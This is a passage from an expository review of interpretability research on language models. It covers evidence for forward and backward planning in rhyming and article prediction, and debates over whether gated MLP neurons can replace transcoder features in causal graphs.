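In the 4B and 8B models, far fewer planning features were active when the models got an "an" case wrong than when they got it right. The smallest models rarely had any, while the 14B model had many whether it was right or wrong. So the mid-sized models have parts of the mechanism but don't activate it reliably.

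In the Spanish task, the researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect, perhaps because Qwen-3 is less capable in Spanish. They had more success with Chinese, in which a measure word comes between a number and a noun and depends on the noun. In ten sentences, they replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. In the smallest model, this produced the expected measure word in about 20 per cent of cases, and the share rose with model size to 52 per cent. Direct effects accounted for around half of this result, so the evidence for a separate planning step is weaker than in the "an" task.

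### Rhyming without preparing for the rhyme

In couplets, a plan has to last for most of a line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if matching vowels alone count as a rhyme.

Its graphs mostly show improvisation. One couplet begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed," and the model continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Features for the rhyme are active at the end of the first line, but have little influence on how the second line starts. Near the end of the second line, "near end of line" features cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme features, which then promote "laid".

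When the researchers strengthened the "near end of line" features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some models then kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the features brought the larger models' rhyming rate below 20 per cent without making their lines less fluent.

The rhyme features at the end of the first line still meet the condition for forward planning. When the researchers suppressed them and added features for a different rhyme, the 8B and 14B models used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time.

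To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the second lines written before and after this change, then had the model complete both sets with the new rhyme features added. If the words in the new lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after those lines, but it did about equally well with both sets. Without the added features, the model still completed the new lines with the original rhyme almost 60 per cent of the time.

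The words in between changed, and in the larger models they changed more than random variation would explain. But these changes didn't make the new rhyme noticeably more likely. A small effect could have gone undetected, because the added features were seven times their original strength and may have masked the influence of the words.

Maar and colleagues' test avoids this problem because the model supplies the last word without the first line or any steering. This may partly explain their more positive conclusion. Their test was also easier to pass for lines written without steering, since the words only had to make the original rhyme more likely than chance.

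Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over a few words. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active in the 14B model slightly before that word, such as a "say night" feature before "in the night". They also strengthened such features while the models continued simple stories. In one story, a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it", but when the "night" feature was strengthened, she "saw a cat in the night". Only about 10 per cent of the 14B model's continuations contained the planned word, changed the words before it to fit and stayed coherent, and smaller models did worse.

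The researchers suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each context needs its own preparation. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage it. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" when it predicts the next word. If it were trained on its own outputs, it would have to continue from the wrong article.

### Where open models look for the rhyme

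In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether other models also use the line break to store a rhyme. They first trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes did better at the line break than at the first word after it, as we would expect if the models had stored a plan there.

They then used pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". During a run with one line, they replaced the activations of a single token, either the rhyme word or the line break, at all layers with those from the other line. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the other word for each choice of token. Each figure comes from 100 completions, but only five pairs of prompts.

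| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3 27B relied on the line break. The others seem to use the earlier rhyme word itself, even where a probe can decode the rhyme from the line break. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't use the line break either.

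In Gemma-3 27B, single-layer changes at the rhyme word mostly stop affecting the next line's rhyme around layer 30, where changes at the line break start to affect it. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads read from the rhyme word, 57 per cent of the lines followed the new rhyme. Replacing everything at the line break in the single best layer made 63 per cent follow it.

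The change at layer 30 shows when Gemma copies the rhyme, but not whether it has already selected a word. It might store only a sound, such as "-ight", and select the word at the end of the line. Ma and Rui's result meets the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but they didn't test the second, which is that the rhyme shapes the words in between.

The results for the rhyme word are even weaker evidence of planning. Changing "fright" to "fear" inside the model is much like changing it in the prompt, and a model that improvises its rhyme at the last moment would also respond to that change. Maar and colleagues' experiments that steered models at the rhyme word have the same problem.

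### The same couplet without a plan

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the "grab it" line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. The model produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers found no feature that met their criteria for planning. Some features responded to sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so they concluded that Gemma had improvised.

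They require a planning feature to promote a specific later word when read with the logit lens. Suppressing the feature must also remove the planned word from the output, and change both the next word and at least one other word before the planned one. A feature for a rhyming sound might not count, because it need not promote any specific word.

The studies require different things of a plan:

| Study | Effect on the planned word or rhyme | Effect on the words before it | Whether the new words favour the new ending |
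|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | A new rhyme replaces it | Not required | Not required |
| Nainani and colleagues | It disappears | They change, including the next one | Not required |
| Maar and colleagues | A new rhyme replaces it | They change | Required; tested without the first line |
| Hanna and Ameisen | It appears because of the plan | They change | Required; tested with and without the added features |

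As in the Dallas experiments, making a word disappear is weaker evidence than replacing it with a chosen one. This matters for the programming tasks on which Nainani and colleagues found a mixture of planning and improvisation. In one task, Gemma had to sort pairs by their second element, which requires writing a comma and later the index 1. When they suppressed a feature that promotes "1", Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the 1 never appeared. This is consistent with Gemma having planned to write the 1, but the 1 would also have disappeared if the suppression had made Gemma close the bracket early for some other reason.

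In another task, they trace a plan for the "2" in a mathematical formula back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the prompt. A feature that early can depend on little more than the word itself and what the first attention layer has copied from earlier words. The feature may help produce the formula, but Gemma is unlikely to have computed by that point that the formula needs a 2.

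## Tracing facts through single neurons

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, promotes the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

This neuron promotes the same word in both contexts, but a researcher who looked only at the passages that activate it would probably call it polysemantic. Neurons like this are one reason most of the causal graphs in earlier sections use transcoder features instead of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that neurons are easier to interpret if we look at what they add to the residual stream. If they are right, we could draw causal graphs using the model's own neurons.

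### What a gated neuron adds

As in the arithmetic experiments, each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream. Qwen models use the same design, called SwiGLU. The activation of one neuron is

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where h is the normalised residual stream and g and u are the neuron's two input directions. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The first reading therefore acts as a gate, which is open when the reading is positive. The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, where w is its output direction.

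| Gate reading | Second reading | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3w |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3w |

A ReLU neuron can only add its output direction w, but a gated neuron can also subtract it. The positive and negative poles, w and −w, can have different meanings. Neuron 2760 has only negative activations when its gate is open, so it promotes "John" by subtracting w, and a label based on w itself would describe the wrong pole.

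Labels based on activating passages can also miss the word. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published automated descriptions of every neuron in this Llama model. By automated measures, the descriptions are about as good as a human expert's, but the one for neuron 2760 does not mention John.

The two kinds of label differ because many combinations of readings can produce the same activation, whereas the neuron's output can vary only in size and sign. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context turns up or down.

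### Two concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which lists the words that a vector makes more likely on average. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

This doesn't contradict the evidence that neurons respond to many things, because the 1 per cent figure is about what a neuron adds, not what activates it. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls neurons that respond to several distinct concepts widespread, and proposes a system of several AI agents to describe them.

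The second kind of mixing is a bigger problem for a causal graph. If a neuron's output promoted both "John" and "tractor", it would promote "tractor" in the question about the Gospel, and other neurons would have to cancel this. Neuron 2760 is easier to deal with because we can use the same label for its effect in both prompts, even though different things activate it.

The 1 per cent figure depends on what the J-lens can detect. The lens could miss a second concept if the neuron adds it as information that doesn't favour any particular word, such as a character count. The figure also depends on what we count as one concept. The neuron promotes the name John, which does not distinguish the apostle from the software. If a later layer's computation depends on which John the prompt is about, that information has to come from elsewhere.

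### Moving an output to another layer

Another objection to tracing facts through single neurons is that models seem to change how they represent a concept from layer to layer, as the tuned lens study reported. A vector that a neuron writes at layer 10 might still be in the residual stream at layer 25 but mean something else there.

One can test whether a neuron's output means the same thing at different layers by adding it at another layer and checking whether it has the same effect. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

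Both findings could be true if, for example, early neurons represent "animal" along one direction and later neurons along another. The model's overall representation of animals would then change with depth, even though the output of each neuron kept its meaning.

The weights between neurons are easier to interpret when a neuron's output keeps the same meaning across layers. Suppose a source neuron has output direction w and a later neuron has input directions g and u. Ignoring normalisation, g · w and u · w measure how much the source contributes to each of the later neuron's readings. These are like the virtual weights between transcoder features, except that each pair of neurons has two. If outputs changed meaning between layers, we could still calculate these numbers, but we could not use the source's label to work out what the later neuron had detected.

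### A fact spread over several neurons

Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and concluded that the model recalls it through several interpretable paths.

A fact can be spread across several neurons and still be readable. Suppose a model has to say who wrote the fourth Gospel, and four neurons affect the scores of "John" and "Luke".

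| What the neuron represents | Effect on "John" | Effect on "Luke" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Last in a series | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Apostles | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| New Testament | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

John leads by 6. If we switch off the John neuron, he still leads by 3. If we also switch off the "last in a series" neuron, he leads by 1. The lead disappears only when we switch off the apostles neuron as well.

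These are only the direct effects. To trace the fact back to the question, we also need to know what activates each neuron. Suppose the word "Gospel" activates the New Testament neuron, which is in an early layer. This neuron opens the gate of the John neuron and provides all the input to the apostles neuron. The word "fourth" separately activates the "last in a series" neuron.

The New Testament neuron has no direct effect on John's lead over Luke. But if we switch it off, the John and apostles neurons switch off too, and the lead falls from 6 to 2. Its whole effect is therefore mediated. The model still answers "John" because the path from "fourth" remains. No single neuron contains the fact in this example, but we can follow both paths and see why the model gives the right answer.

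Facts that can be read this way can still be hard to delete. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap examined published models that other researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

The same study checked whether neurons do what their labels suggest. Neurons chosen for what activates them and what they add generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. We would not expect these results if the labels were mostly wrong.

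### From city to state in Llama

Neurons can also represent the intermediate step in the Dallas question. Arora, Wu and colleagues traced questions about cities, states and capitals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), is from Transluce, the organisation that published the neuron descriptions.

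The Haiku result relies on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which can misrepresent the steps a model takes. The Llama result doesn't rely on a transcoder, so a separate step for the state is not just an artifact of transcoders. Haiku could still work differently from Llama.

Arora and colleagues also found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model matched a verb to its subject. They conclude that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) do. Part of the earlier gap in sparsity came from the attribution method and closed when the researchers used a stronger one.

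The choice of attribution method matters because a gated neuron multiplies its inputs. The effects of removing each input separately can therefore add up to twice the total effect, as in the toy model where Austin needed both Dallas and Texas. A graph of gated neurons needs a rule for dividing credit between the inputs, such as half to each, and the edge weights depend on that rule.

### Whether most neurons have one main job

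The strongest claims for neurons come from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. In an informal essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers mistook ordinary generalisation for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables but not to a snail's shell. The response to pool tables is evidence for his explanation beyond the original examples, because a neuron for cats and cars would not be expected to respond to them.

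Superposition should also get worse in smaller networks, which have less room. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, he found neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. This is a good argument against superposition in these image models, but language models have to represent many more kinds of information.

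Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand about 2 to 4 per cent.

The offshoots make the estimate depend on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. This history explains why the neuron responds to all three, but someone who saw only the neuron after training could reasonably call it polysemantic.

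The number of functions a neuron seems to have also depends on the activation threshold. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines, which count as additional functions if weak activations are included. Some of its activations seemed unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word was "boat". The tool had used only earlier text, so it missed what the neuron was predicting, much as the description of neuron 2760 leaves out "John".

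In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70 per cent have one main meaning. The sampling error of about 4 percentage points is too small to explain the increase, and GPT-2 XL has not changed, so it must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

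Critics suspect that the essay's standard for saying a neuron has one meaning explains much of its results. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

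The blogger thezvi considers the essay a solid contribution but "in some ways overstated", and points out that 1.7 and 90 per cent are not comparable. He also quotes an observer who found that the most enthusiastic reactions came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers were much less impressed.

It is easy to find a common theme after seeing all the examples. Cammarata found a neuron that was mostly active on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr". The explanation may well be right, but a researcher who keeps looking until the examples fit will rarely conclude that a neuron is polysemantic, so we also need to check whether a description predicts the neuron's activity on new text.

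### Subcircuits and modes

Goodfire's more detailed study from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token.

They first removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in every run. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so on ordinary text most of the useful computation seems to be in the strongest activations. But an average over ordinary text can hide damage to harder tasks. For example, removing J-lens vectors from Sonnet harmed its answers to two-hop questions far more than its ordinary predictions.

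To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons activate it in a given context and which later neurons use its output. They call the result a subcircuit. They then group a neuron's subcircuits into modes, each representing one role. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the others.

One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. A rare mode is easy to miss. If only one in 200 of this neuron's strong activations were for tornadoes, a random sample of 50 would include no tornado cases 78 per cent of the time. The label "Colorado" would seem complete, and a graph for a tornado prompt would contain a puzzling Colorado node.

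The number of modes we count in a neuron also depends on how we compare its subcircuits. The John neuron has one mode if we compare only what it adds in its two contexts, but we would probably count two if we also compared what activates it, as ADAG does when it groups features.

Tigges and colleagues then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways.

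| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron is active in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulate its activity token by token | Recovers 73% of the damage that could be repaired after ablation |
| Write text that activates it | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

The prediction test is the easiest to pass. A description such as "places in the American West" is too broad for a Colorado neuron, but it would still distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text fairly well. The accuracy would also be less impressive in a search for rare activations. If a neuron is active in one of 1,000 passages and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of the rest, the judge will wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it correctly identifies.

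The simulation tests more of the description, because the predicted activity replaces the neuron's real activity inside the model. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation could remove 0.08 of this increase, a score of 73 per cent means the simulation based on the description removes about 0.058. But this result covers only strong activations, which the researchers can describe best. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

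The results may also depend on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's weak activations or rare modes could matter much more in those situations than in ordinary text.

### Transcoders against neurons

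Before these studies, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic compared neurons with transcoders in an 18-layer model. They kept only neurons above a certain level of activity and set the rest to zero. Raising the threshold makes the remaining neurons easier to interpret but removes more of the computation. Transcoders did better on both interpretability and completeness, though the researchers said graphs made from neurons could still give useful insights.

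This is hard to reconcile with Goodfire's result, in which removing over 90 per cent of Qwen's activations had little effect on its performance. However, the models and measures are very different. Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts where the model was very confident, whereas average loss includes many easy tokens. A fairer comparison would use the same model and prompts, and would label neurons by what they add as well as by what activates them.

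A graph made from neurons has no replacement error, because it uses the model's own MLP layers. Switching off a node changes the part of the model that the node describes. Such a graph also can't skip steps as a CLT can, because each neuron reads and writes at its own layer. It could therefore help show whether Denmark features really strengthen later Copenhagen features in the analogy that produced two different graphs. Fixed attention patterns would remain a limitation.

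The main drawback is the number of nodes. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 per token, and nearly all of them have nonzero activations. If we kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent, as in the Qwen experiment, about 36,000 would remain, compared with about 235 active features in the CLT for Haiku. The circuits that Arora and colleagues found are much smaller because they include only neurons that matter for one task. But pruning brings back some of the incompleteness that using neurons was meant to avoid, because the graph leaves out the combined effect of thousands of small contributions, even though it has no error nodes.

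Facts are also spread over many neurons, so a graph may need a group of neurons to represent what a transcoder represents with one feature. Someone then has to decide which neurons belong together, as with supernodes. Even if every neuron has a good description, the group may do something that none of the descriptions cover. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda has a similar worry, that combinations make it hard to guarantee a complete picture of a model. Haiku's character counting is a milder example, since its mechanism became clear only from the curve that the features formed together.
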